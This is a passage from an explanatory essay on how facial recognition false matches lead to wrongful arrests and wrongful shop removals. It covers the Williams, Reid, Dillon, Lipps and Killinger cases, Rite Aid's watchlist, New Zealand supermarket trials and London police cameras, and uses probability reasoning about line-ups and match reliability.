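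Suppose half of all witnesses choose someone even when the culprit is absent, roughly the rate of mistaken identification that Fitzgerald gives for laboratory studies, and half pick the culprit when he is present. In a fair line-up of six, an innocent suspect gets a sixth of the mistaken choices, so about 8% of witnesses pick him. If he gets half of those choices because he looks most like the culprit, 25% pick him. Being picked therefore multiplies the odds that a suspect is the culprit by 6 in the fair line-up but only by 2 in the unfair one. For the top candidate from a search without a threshold, the chance of being the right person rises from 9% to 37% if he is picked in the fair line-up, and to 17% if he is picked in the unfair one.

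An investigator who also had a reviewer's approval might multiply the odds by 3 and then by 6, and get a probability of 64%. If the likeness has cut both multipliers to 2, the correct probability is 28%.

Fitzgerald argues this from how line-ups work and offers no experiment in which witnesses see the top result of a large search. Older cases show that the danger is real when someone becomes a suspect because of his appearance. Thomas Haynesworth, an innocent man, became a suspect after a crime victim pointed him out in the street, and four more victims then chose him in line-ups. Some arrests that followed false face matches also involved mistaken witnesses, according to an account of five cases in Inquest, an online magazine about criminal justice.

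Good fillers are hard to choose. *Towards synthetic fillers for fair photo lineups* (2026), which explores the use of AI-made faces as fillers, describes how witnesses who see all the faces at once tend to compare them and pick the closest match, a problem known as relative judgement. If the fillers merely fit a description such as "thin man in his twenties", the closest match will often be the lookalike from the search. Police could ask the software for fillers who resemble the suspect more, but Mueller and colleagues warn that such line-ups may be unfair, because the software rates similarity differently from people. One man may stand out to a witness even when all the faces have similar scores.

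A line-up can also be unreliable because the witness has already seen the matched man's photograph. *Digital Detectives* (2021), a study of witnesses who search for suspects online, reviews earlier work in which looking at mugshots made people less able to identify the culprit later. Witnesses also tend to choose the same face again, whether or not their first choice was right. In one field study, witnesses identified suspects in the street and later picked 84% of them again at a line-up. Some of those suspects must have been guilty, so the figure does not measure how often witnesses repeat a mistake. But a second choice of the same face adds little to the first, because the witness may be remembering the photograph and not the crime.

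## How have false matches led to wrongful arrests?

A false match usually leads to an arrest only when people make other mistakes too. An officer or witness agrees that the face matches, nobody checks where the person was at the time, and a judge signs a warrant without knowing how police identified the suspect. The most detailed accounts are allegations in lawsuits brought by the people arrested. Courts have rarely tested these allegations, but police statements and dropped charges confirm some of them.

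### Robert Williams, Detroit

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed. In *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group that helped represent him, calls it the first publicly reported wrongful arrest from a false face match. Unless another source is named, the details here come from his side's account in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023).

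On 2 October 2018, a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. He spent two minutes inside, wore a baseball cap and had his back to the cameras for most of it. Five months later, a detective chose a still from the footage and asked for a face search. The Michigan State Police ran it and sent back a report naming Williams, because the still had matched the photograph on his expired driving licence. The state also had his current licence photograph, which did not come up as a likely match.

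The missing second photograph should have made the detectives cautious. If Williams had been the thief, both of his pictures should have scored fairly high, although the software might have missed one because the still was so poor. The report gave no similarity score and no other candidates, and Detroit police asked for neither. It did state, in capital letters, that the result was only a lead and not probable cause, the standard US police must meet to arrest someone.

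A new detective took over the case in May 2019 and tried to confirm the match with a line-up of six photographs. A salesperson had talked to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but Shinola did not want to force its employees to appear in court, so the detective asked a security consultant instead. She had seen the thief only in the same video, and another detective had already told her that face recognition had found a match. She picked Williams while holding a still from the video, with both detectives standing beside her.

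She had done the same task as the software, with footage from the same cameras, so her choice added very little evidence. In his request for a warrant, the detective nevertheless presented it as an identification from a photo line-up, without mentioning that she hadn't witnessed the theft. He reported a "hit" from face recognition without saying that the still was blurred or the licence out of date. He also left out that he thought the same man had stolen from other shops, and that police had a number plate from those thefts that had no link to Williams.

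A sergeant from the timekeeping office with no experience of investigations approved the request. The prosecutor's office and a magistrate approved it in August 2019 without seeing the video. More than four months later, officers arrested Williams on his front lawn in front of his wife and two young daughters. By then the department had banned face searches for non-violent thefts. Police held him for about 30 hours and released him with the charge still pending. He had been driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft.

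Detroit's police did not seriously dispute that Williams's arrest was a mistake. James Craig, the chief at the time, told the city's police oversight board that the detective had done "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department blamed the investigation rather than the technology, Wray (2021) reported when Williams sued. The city settled the lawsuit for $300,000 (White, 2024).

### Randal Reid, Georgia and Louisiana

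Detroit's warrant request at least mentioned face recognition, but the judge who signed the warrant in Randal Reid's case did not know about the face search.

In June 2022, someone used a stolen credit card to buy two handbags for more than $8,000 from a shop outside New Orleans. A detective in the Jefferson Parish Sheriff's Office ran a face from the security footage through Clearview AI, whose software compares faces with photographs gathered from the web. The software matched the face to Reid, a Black man who lived in Georgia. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that the detective's sworn statement did not mention the software. He wrote that "a credible source" had identified Reid and that Reid's driving licence photograph appeared to fit the man in the video, which was hardly a separate check because the software had already picked Reid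 for his resemblance to that man.

A detective in Baton Rouge then used the same identification to get a second warrant, for the theft of more than $10,000 worth of designer goods. Anyone who looked Reid up would have found that two police forces wanted him for different crimes, but both warrants depended on the same search.

Georgia police stopped Reid on a motorway the day after Thanksgiving in 2022 and jailed him. He had never been to Louisiana. His family hired a lawyer there, who sent the sheriff's office photographs and videos of him. The man in the footage was considerably heavier and lacked Reid's mole, according to the lawsuit described in *AI facial recognition tech leads to wave of lawsuits from Black plaintiffs* (Thanawala, 2023). The sheriff's office withdrew the warrants, and Reid left jail after six days. Phone records later showed he had been in Georgia at the time of the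 theft.

The sheriff's office had also obtained, and later recalled, warrants against two other people over the same theft. All the sworn statements cited "a credible source", and the same judge signed every warrant. In January 2023, a senior officer reminded commanders that a face match is only a lead and that an arrest needs more evidence. The office paid Reid $200,000 in May 2025 without admitting fault, so no court ruled on whether the detective had misled the judge.

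### Robert Dillon, Florida

Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber, lives in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles from Jacksonville Beach. Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man tried to lure a young child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The responding officer watched the security video but did not copy it. He photographed the screen with his phone, according to the lawsuit quoted in Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026). The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

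An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the pictures through face recognition the following month. In their first filing, the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), Dillon's lawyers say that the office used FACES. The sheriff of Pinellas County has operated this system since 2001, and it holds mugshots and driving licence photographs from across Florida. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) refers to several systems, including FACES, so another program may have produced the result. The investigating officer recorded the result as a 93% match.

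The officer then showed a photo line-up to a restaurant employee, who picked Dillon. The officer never showed the child any photographs, according to CBS News. The ACLU's lawyers argue that a line-up is unreliable when a face search has picked the suspect.

Dillon's lawyers also say that police withheld evidence against the match from the court. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) describes these omissions. A restaurant manager had described the culprit as a regular customer, but Dillon lived five hours away and had told police that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. Number plate cameras had not recorded his car anywhere near the restaurant around the date of the crime. Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search* reports that police also never asked for the restaurant's mobile orders, payments or customer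 accounts, any of which might have identified the culprit.

The manager's remark that the culprit was a regular should have been enough to change the officer's mind. In the earlier example, the top candidate from a search without a threshold had a 17% chance of being the right person after a witness picked him from an unfair line-up. If a manager is nine times as likely to call a culprit a regular when the culprit lives nearby as when he lives 300 miles away, as Dillon did, Dillon's chance of being the culprit falls from 17% to about 2%.

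Police arrested Dillon at his home in August 2024. He spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to pay for his release. Prosecutors dropped the charges more than two months later, after his lawyer gave them evidence that he had been at work that day. Getting the arrest removed from his record then took nearly a year. Jacksonville Beach police promoted the investigating officer to corporal in December 2024.

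Dillon sued in June 2026. The Jacksonville Beach police and the Jacksonville sheriff declined to comment, but the Pinellas sheriff's office responded in ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026). It said its training makes clear that face recognition is only an investigative tool and that results "are never 'matches'". It also said the officer who treated a place on a candidate list as grounds for arrest is solely liable. Nobody now argues that Dillon was the culprit, but the parties dispute who is to blame for his arrest. A court has yet to decide whether the officer deliberately withheld evidence.

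### Angela Lipps, Tennessee and North Dakota

In April and May 2025, women with fake identity cards, including a fake US Army ID, stole thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo put a photograph from a fake ID through their own face recognition software, which returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. West Fargo police gave her name to Fargo detectives at the detectives' request.

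According to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026), a Fargo detective compared the bank's surveillance video with Lipps's social media pictures and driving licence and judged that she was the woman in the video. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that her lawyers say the two women differed in build, facial features and tattoos. The lawyers have seen no sign that anyone checked whether Lipps had travelled to North Dakota.

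Fargo's detectives had also misunderstood what West Fargo had searched. They assumed that the surveillance pictures had gone through face recognition too, as the police chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). According to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*, the charging documents repeated the mistake by stating that software had identified Lipps as the woman in the surveillance videos.

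The software may have matched the photograph correctly. A fraudster can put anybody's photograph on a fake card, and it is not clear whose was on this one. If the forger had copied a picture of Lipps from the internet, the search found the right person, and the mistake was to think she had used the card. If the photograph showed another woman, Lipps was a lookalike. In either case, the match could not show who had used the card at the bank.

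A judge issued a warrant, and police in Tennessee arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025, while she was looking after a neighbour's children. She was held in a Tennessee jail while the authorities dealt with alleged probation violations in an older, unrelated case. She also contested her transfer to North Dakota, according to FindLaw, a legal information site. The match was therefore not the only reason for the delay. She reached the county jail in Fargo on 30 October, and a court set a $100,000 bond that she could not pay.

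Fargo police say they did not know until 5 December that she was there, according to the timeline in Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026). But Kramer reports in *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error* that an email showed six Fargo detectives had received notice of her arrest in July. On 12 December, her lawyer told police about alibi evidence, including bank records that placed her in Tennessee. The charges were dropped 11 days later. She was released on Christmas Eve after 163 days in custody, having lost her home and her car.

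On 17 March 2026, Zibolski defended the investigation and its "checks and balances", but on 24 March he said that his department had made mistakes. He apologised for the damage to public trust, though not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. He banned his detectives from using West Fargo's system. He had found no malicious conduct and suggested that the cause was a lack of knowledge or an oversight, according to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026).

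Lipps sued the city and the detective in September 2026 (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). Fargo's lawyers have denied all her allegations and asked the judge to dismiss the $10 million claim for good (Electric 94.9, 2026, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit*). The chief has also pointed out that a prosecutor and a judge both agreed there was probable cause, but they based their decisions on what the police had told them.

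### Other known cases

Detroit police made three of the known wrongful arrests. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* reports that each followed a line-up that police held only because of a face search. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit* describes one of them, the arrest of Michael Oliver. Police arrested him in July 2019, before Williams, but his arrest came to light later. The main source for the Florida cases is Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*.

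| Person | What failed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Oliver, Detroit | The probe was a distorted still from a phone video that did not clearly show the culprit's face | More than two days in jail, accused of snatching a phone |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit | Police held a line-up with no evidence against her except the face search | Arrested for carjacking when eight months pregnant |
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey | Police arrested him after a face recognition error | Ten days in jail |
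| Jalil Richardson, arrested over a Florida car theft | The victim picked him from a line-up, and nobody checked whether he had been in Florida | Over 50 days in jail by his own account, three months according to the ACLU |
| Beau Burgess, New Smyrna Beach, Florida | Police reportedly relied on a result from FACES | Wrongly arrested in 2025 |

Richardson's time sheets showed that he was at work in North Carolina when the thief took the car. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which had also run the search in Dillon's case, objected to calling his arrest an AI misidentification, because the victim had picked him from a line-up. But if a face search put him in that line-up, the victim's choice adds little evidence that he was the thief. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) blames such arrests on police who treat face-search candidates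 as probable cause.

### How many cases are there?

In June 2026, the ACLU knew of 15 people whom police in ten US states had wrongly arrested after a false match. CBS News put the number at more than a dozen. News4JAX (2026) reported more than two dozen since 2019 and attributed the figure to Dillon's lawyers. The ACLU represents Dillon, so either its count and the News4JAX figure use different definitions or one is mistaken.

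Definitions matter when the numbers are this small. Lipps belongs on a list of people wrongly arrested because of a face search, but perhaps not on a list of false matches. A count of police searches would leave out a man in Reno, Nevada, who was arrested after a casino's system picked him out. A list of arrests would leave out the two other people in the Louisiana handbag case, whose warrants the sheriff recalled, unless police had acted on the warrants.

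The true number is probably higher than any of these, because a case becomes known only if the arrested person finds out that police ran a face recognition search. Police often do not mention the search, and the affidavit in Reid's case did not. In a brief for Woodruff's appeal, the ACLU (2024) cites an investigation by Douglas MacMillan and colleagues which found that police seldom disclose their use of face recognition. A defendant who hears only that a "credible source" named him may never learn why he became a suspect.

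A wrongful arrest may stay unknown unless someone makes it public. When prosecutors drop a charge early, there is no trial and often no explanation. Clearing a person's name can also remove evidence of the mistake, as with Dillon, whose arrest no longer appears on his record. Lipps's story came out more than two months after her release, and her lawyers doubt that Fargo's police would have admitted anything if she had not come forward.

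A guilty plea can hide a false match. An innocent person who cannot afford bail may have to choose between months in jail awaiting trial and a plea that lets him go home. If he pleads guilty, the records show a correct match and a solved crime. S.T.O.P., a New York group that campaigns against surveillance, says nobody knows how many people wrongly identified by the software are still in jail.

The known cases also suggest that the people who get cleared tend to have unusually good alibis. Reid, Dillon, Lipps and Richardson all lived hundreds of miles from the crimes, and could show it with phone, bank or work records. The distances are partly due to the size of the galleries, since most lookalikes in a statewide or national collection live far from any given crime. But some must live nearby, and a lookalike who was asleep at home ten streets away would find it much harder to prove his innocence.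 I expect such people to be missing from the lists of known cases.

### The missing denominator

The share of arrests following face searches that are wrongful is unknown in the United States, because nobody has published the total number of either wrongful arrests or all arrests that followed a search. If police had made 1,000 such arrests since 2019, the 15 wrongful ones counted by the ACLU would be 1.5% of them. If police had made 100,000, the share would be 0.015%. If only one wrongful arrest in ten becomes known, those figures rise to 15% and 0.15%, so the plausible range runs from 0.015% to 15%.

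Dividing wrongful arrests by the number of searches would measure something different, because most searches do not lead to an arrest. If one search in 10,000 led to a wrongful arrest, the error rate would look tiny, but police in England and Wales run enough searches that about 25 people a year would be wrongly arrested.

James Craig, the former Detroit police chief, said that if police used facial recognition by itself to identify someone, "96 percent of the time it would misidentify". Campaigners often quote this as an error rate, but it was an informal remark about leads, not a measurement of wrongful arrests or anything else. The figure is still believable. A search without a threshold might rank the culprit first 90% of the time when he is in the gallery. If he was in the gallery in only about one search in 23, the top candidate would be wrong 96% of the time. With worse pictures, the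 search would rank him first less often, so the error rate could be the same even if he was in the gallery more often.

Detroit may eventually produce a better figure. Its settlement with Williams requires an audit of every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to get an arrest warrant, according to the ACLU of Michigan. The audit starts from the searches, so it can find people who never sued.

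### Who gets arrested

Most of the early known cases involved Black people. All three people in the Detroit cases were Black, according to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*, and by September 2023 at least five Black plaintiffs had sued police over such arrests. There are three main explanations, which can all be true.

NIST and the National Physical Laboratory have found that many algorithms make more false matches between Black faces. How much this matters depends on whether the search has a threshold, a minimum similarity score for returning a match. Suppose half of the searches for people who aren't in the database are for Black people, and a false match is five times as likely for them as for everyone else. With a threshold, about 83% of the people wrongly returned would be Black. Without one, every such search returns an innocent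 person, whatever the algorithm's error rates, so about half would be Black. The difference between groups could then matter only during review, if higher scores made reviewers more confident.

It is also unclear how the algorithm behind Williams's match performed. The state police used software from DataWorks, which recommends algorithms by Rank One or NEC. Williams's lawyers point out that Rank One's entries in a NIST study made far more false matches for Black people than for white people. NEC did not submit its algorithms to that part of the study.

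The gallery is another possible cause. If police have photographed a larger share of Black residents than of white ones, a search for a Black suspect will find a closer lookalike. Supporters of the technology told the Associated Press that the vast majority of the pictures searched are mugshots, which would strengthen this effect. But it does not explain the two best-known early cases, because Williams had no convictions and was matched through a driving licence photo, and Clearview's gallery comes from the web.

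Police decide which crimes and neighbourhoods to use face search on, which affects whose faces are searched. If 80% of the people in Detroit's probe photos were Black, there would be about a 50% chance that all three people wrongly arrested would be Black, even if the algorithm treated everyone alike. Three cases from one city are therefore weak evidence of a biased algorithm. Line-ups can add to the problem because people tend to be worse at telling apart faces of another race, and the consultant who picked Williams was white.

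The known cases are too few to show how much the algorithm and the gallery each contributed. Laboratory tests are much better evidence of biased algorithms than the arrests are. But neither the algorithm nor the gallery can explain why police arrested the people the search returned. In every case with a detailed account, police had, or could easily have got, evidence that pointed to someone else and did not use it.

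### What police say they gain

Police and other supporters say that face search has helped to catch drug dealers, solve killings, find missing people and rescue victims of trafficking. For example, after ten men escaped from a New Orleans jail in 2025, a privately run camera network with face recognition spotted one of them, and police recaptured him. The city's police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, cited security when she asked for live alerts from the network to resume.

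The best numbers come from London's live cameras, whose correct alerts far outnumber the false ones. The United States has no comparable record for searches of still pictures after a crime, the kind of search that led to the wrongful arrests of Williams, Reid and Dillon. Without such a record, we can't calculate how often these searches help or how often they cause harm. Even a full count of solved cases would overstate the benefit, because detectives would have solved some of them without a face search. Estimating how many they would not have solved would require comparing similar cases with and without a search.

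## What goes wrong when cameras look for people on a watchlist?

A live camera system at a shop door compares every customer's face with a watchlist, and almost none of those customers are on it. When the system raises an alert, staff have moments to decide what to do before the customer moves on, whereas a detective looking for a thief after a crime runs one search and can take weeks to check the result.

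A false match by a live camera harms a passer-by, who need not be in any database, while a false match in a search of a photo gallery harms someone pictured in it.

A bad picture also does more damage on a watchlist than in a single search. A detective who searches with a blurred still gets one unreliable set of results, but if a shop puts that still on its watchlist, the software compares it with every customer until somebody deletes it.

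### How Rite Aid built its watchlist

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of its American shops at various times between 2012 and 2020. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued and immediately settled with the company. Unless another source is named, the details here come from the FTC's complaint, which no court tested. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and called the system a limited pilot, according to Retail TouchPoints' *FTC Imposes 5-Year Ban on Rite Aid's 'Reckless' Use* (2023).

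Rite Aid's watchlist included people the company suspected of crimes in its shops and some the police were looking for. Managers trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to at least tens of thousands of people. The company generally kept the pictures indefinitely.

Staff took pictures from security cameras and mobile phones, and sometimes photographed an identity card or a video monitor. Company rules called for even lighting, a neutral expression and a face turned to the camera, but staff regularly added pictures that did not meet these standards. One employee told the supplier that most of the pictures from the face recognition cameras were inadequate. The cameras did not adjust to changing daylight, and many of the incidents happened at night, when the cameras' pictures were worst.

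Rite Aid never tested the software's accuracy. Its first supplier's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification, and Rite Aid did not ask that supplier or the next for test results.

### One picture, a thousand alerts

Between December 2019 and July 2020, Rite Aid staff recorded thousands of false alerts, even though they recorded an outcome for only about a third of all alerts. The FTC found signs of many more false alerts by looking at where alerts occurred. Over 5,000 came from shops more than 100 miles from the shop that had added the person to the watchlist. More than 2,000 came so soon after an alert for the same person in a distant city that the person could not plausibly have been in both places.

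A few pictures caused a large share of the trouble. One set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 shops from coast to coast. The FTC describes three others in detail:

| Where staff added the picture | Alerts by July 2020 | Where the alerts came from | Outcomes that staff recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Bronx, New York, May 2020 | Over 1,000 | More than 99% in or near Los Angeles | All "Bad Match", but for fewer than 3% of the alerts |
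| Near Seattle, November 2019 | Hundreds | Over half in or near New York, a quarter around Los Angeles, under 10% near Seattle | Over three-quarters "Bad Match" |
| Norfolk, Virginia, November 2019 | Hundreds | Mostly in or near Detroit, New York and Philadelphia | Over 100 "Bad Matches" |

The Bronx picture caused nearly 5% of Rite Aid's alerts in the period, so the whole system produced a little over 20,000. The list held at least tens of thousands of people, so the average entry caused about one alert at most, and the Bronx picture caused about a thousand times as many. Poor image quality is a likely reason for the difference. Rite Aid kept all three pictures on the list after they had caused numerous false alerts.

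Sharing one list across the country led to more false alerts. Suppose a chain has 200 shops, each of which adds 100 people to the list and sees 1,000 customers a day, and the software makes one false match per million comparisons. If each shop checks customers against all 20,000 people, it gets about 20 false alerts a day. If it checks only its own 100, it gets one every ten days. Thieves mostly return to shops near where they live, so the longer list catches few extra thieves. If two people from a shop's own list walk in each day, about 95% of alerts are correct with the local list, compared with 9% with the national one.

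Rite Aid used face recognition mostly in areas where white people were not the largest group. These areas had about 20% of its shops but about 60% of the shops with face recognition, so a shop there was about six times as likely to have the cameras as a shop elsewhere. Customers in these areas would therefore have been exposed to more errors even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone. Low-scoring alerts were more often false, and alerts tended to score lower in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, and when the person on the watchlist had a typically feminine name. This evidence about race and sex is indirect, because Rite Aid did not track who set off its false alerts, but it agrees with NIST's laboratory findings.

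### What staff did with an alert

An alert arrived on an employee's phone with the watchlist picture, the live picture and an instruction. For most people on the list the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the customer to leave and calling the police if they refused. In other cases, staff were supposed to watch the customer or call the police straight away. The employee was supposed to act only if the match looked right, but generally did not see the match score.

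Rite Aid's policy was to give these employees one or two hours of training, but it almost never recorded that they had received it. The training mostly covered how to use the website and the app. It did not cover how to compare two faces, which is difficult even for passport officers who do it every day.

Staff were also supposed to call out the name on the watchlist before asking anyone to leave. By July 2020 most entries had no name, and staff recorded thousands of cases of asking customers to leave over a nameless entry. When an alert told staff to observe the customer or offer help, they recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them.

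In one incident, the system matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked her to leave before they realised the mistake. An error this obvious should have been the easiest kind for a human reviewer to catch. In another incident, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. Her mother missed work because the girl was so distressed.

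The settlement bans Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The company must also delete the pictures it collected and any algorithms built from them, according to the FTC's summary. If Rite Aid later uses any automated biometric security system, it must test the system, give written notice to each person it adds to the system, and run a complaints procedure. A federal judge entered the order on 26 February 2024, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*.

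### Jason Killinger, Reno

A business's alert can lead to an arrest if the police accept it. On 17 September 2023, Jason Killinger, a long-haul UPS driver, stopped at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, during a break. The casino's software reported a 100% match with a man the casino had banned for sleeping there.

Killinger says he showed the police officer, Richard Jager, several identity documents, a UPS pay stub and his vehicle registration. Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability* quotes a body camera recording in which Jager told Killinger that he might have "a doppelgänger running around", but reasoned that the software, the pictures and Killinger's driving licence photograph all pointed to one man with two identities. Killinger says Jager also accused him of getting a fake licence from a friend at the licensing office. He spent half a day in detention before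 his fingerprints proved who he was.

Jager counted Killinger's likeness to the banned man as evidence three times. The only evidence that did not depend on it was Killinger's licence, pay stub and vehicle registration. If the casino's alert was as reliable as those of London's police cameras, where about 199 in 200 were right, the alert alone would mean a 99.5% chance that Killinger was the banned man. If one banned man in 1,000 would carry all three documents in the same false name, while nearly every innocent driver could produce them, the documents would cut that chance to about 17%.

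Killinger settled with the casino for an undisclosed sum and sued Jager. At a deposition on 22 January 2026, Jager took full responsibility. He testified that an arrest based on face recognition requires corroboration and that this one had none, according to the amended complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. This Is Reno (2026), a local news outlet, reported that he also said he had received no training in face recognition. A detective testified that she was told not to write a report after she concluded that Jager had wrongly jailed Killinger, according to a news story listed by the AI Incident Database.

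In March 2026 Judge Miranda Du ruled that Jager had qualified immunity for the arrest. Qualified immunity shields US officials from many claims for damages. Other claims against him, including excessive force and fabrication of evidence, went ahead. Du also let Killinger add the city as a defendant, which he did in an amended complaint in April. Our Town Reno reports that Jager has said arrests based on face recognition happened many times, and Killinger's lawyers can now investigate whether such arrests were police practice.

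The city's lawyers have suggested in court filings that the casino's software had a reputation for reliability, according to Biometric Update. That reputation would help explain why an officer trusted the software over a pile of documents, but it would not show that the software was accurate. Burt (2026) reported in September, in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*, that the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, had taken up Killinger's case. By mid-October, the city's liability depended on how it had trained its police, according to Burt (2026) in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

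### Supermarkets in New Zealand

A more careful operator can do much better than Rite Aid. The supermarket company Foodstuffs North Island tried face recognition in 25 of its New Zealand shops between February and September 2024, while the country's Privacy Commissioner ran an inquiry. Two trained employees had to verify each alert, according to the national broadcaster, RNZ (2025).

Supermarket staff in New Zealand approached the wrong person nine times and asked two of those shoppers to leave, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New Zealand privacy inquiry into supermarket use of facial recognition technology*. In December 2024, a woman who had been wrongly removed from a supermarket in Rotorua took a discrimination claim to the country's Human Rights Review Tribunal.

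Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* reports that the cameras scanned more than 225.9 million faces. Nine mistakes in that number would be one in 25 million, a rate that makes the system look more accurate than it is. The cameras made roughly 50,000 scans per shop per day, far more than a supermarket's likely number of customers, so they presumably scanned each shopper many times. The nine are also only the mistakes that came to light. A shopper who left quietly when challenged might never have been counted.

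The nine wrongful approaches cannot be compared with Rite Aid's thousands of false alerts either, because staff recognised and ignored some of those alerts. A fair comparison would need the share of approaches that were wrong at each company, but Rite Aid kept too few records to calculate its share.

In June 2025, New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner found that Foodstuffs North Island's trial of facial recognition complied with the Privacy Act, although the intrusion on privacy was high (Office of the Privacy Commissioner, *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*). He also found that the trial had reduced harmful behaviour, but Warner, in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, quotes his warning that this was "not a green light" for other retailers. Foodstuffs called the trial a success and pointed to the assaults and threats its staff face. Sagen, in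 *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a post for a civil liberties group, argues that the inquiry's own report gives reason to worry about accuracy.

The effect of race remained unclear. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner noted in *Privacy Commissioner comment on FRT trial* that the software had not been trained on New Zealand's population, which raised concerns about Māori, Pasifika, Indian and Asian shoppers. It also said that staff still have to confront the person they suspect, who may react emotionally or even violently. Face recognition does not make that confrontation safer, and a false match leads staff to confront someone who has good reason to be angry.

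### Shaun Thompson, London

In 2024 the Metropolitan Police's cameras in central London matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker who campaigns against knife crime, to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped him. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*.

Putting a man on a watchlist exposes his brothers to false alerts. The force's low overall rate of false alerts does little to protect them. A brother who looks enough like the wanted man could set off an alert each time he passes the cameras, and an officer comparing the two faces would see a real likeness.

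Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, asked the High Court to rule that the force's September 2024 policy on live cameras was unlawful. They argued that it gave officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to look for. On 21 April 2026 the court rejected the claim and held that the policy complied with the rights to privacy, expression and assembly (Local Government Lawyer, *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*). Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported that day that an appeal was planned.

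The judgment is about the policy, so it does not show that officers treated Thompson properly or that the software is fair. The judges said the risk of racial discrimination had been "no more than faintly asserted", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the challenge's narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

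### Removal, shame and the next visit

A wrongful arrest after a police face search usually harms a person far more than a false match at a shop door. Angela Lipps spent 163 days in custody, while a shopper who is told to leave may lose only a few minutes. But the shopper may also be accused in front of her children or her employer, as some of Rite Aid's customers were, or leave a pharmacy without her medicine.

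The same person can be wrongly flagged repeatedly. If a woman shops once a week and looks enough like someone on the watchlist to set off an alert on half her visits, she will set off 26 alerts a year. Proving who she is settles only one of them, because the other person's picture stays on the list and the software will compare her with it again next week. The shop could delete the picture, raise the threshold for a match or record her as a known lookalike, but recording her would normally mean storing the face of a customer who has done nothing wrong.

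An arrest at least leaves documents that a lawyer can demand, but Rite Aid told its employees not to reveal that it used face recognition, so customers could not tell that software had flagged them. Several customers thought staff had stopped them because of their race. They could complain about the employee, but they could not ask the company to check the match, remove the picture or warn its other shops.

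## What does a face-search engine return for a synthetic face?

Unlike a face filmed by a shop camera, which belongs to a real person even when the software matches it to the wrong one, a synthetic face may belong to nobody. Face-search engines such as PimEyes will still search for it, because the software can make a template from any realistic face.

A synthetic face does not belong to a real person, so the chance that the right person is in the gallery, q, is zero. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a match is right is then also zero, however high its similarity score, and any real person a user identifies from the results is the wrong person. The search may still find copies of the synthetic picture itself, for example on a fake profile, and those can help to show where it came from.

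### How much of a real person is in the picture?

Some synthetic faces are entirely invented, but people also use generative models to complete or sharpen photographs and to draw a face from other evidence.

| Picture | What comes from a real person | Could the right person be in the index? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented face | Nothing, though it may resemble people in the training photographs | No |
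| Masked face that a model has completed | The eyes, the brow and whatever else the mask left visible | Yes |
| Blurred face that a model has sharpened | The rough shape and any detail that survived the blur | Yes |
| Face drawn from DNA, a skull or a witness's description | Sex and ancestry, some of the shape, or only what the witness remembers | Yes |

For the last three kinds of picture, q can be as high as for an ordinary photograph. The hit rate is lower because part of the face is wrong. The wrong part also affects the score of every stranger in the index. The software cannot distinguish the pixels a camera recorded from those a model generated.

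### Why the missing features come out typical

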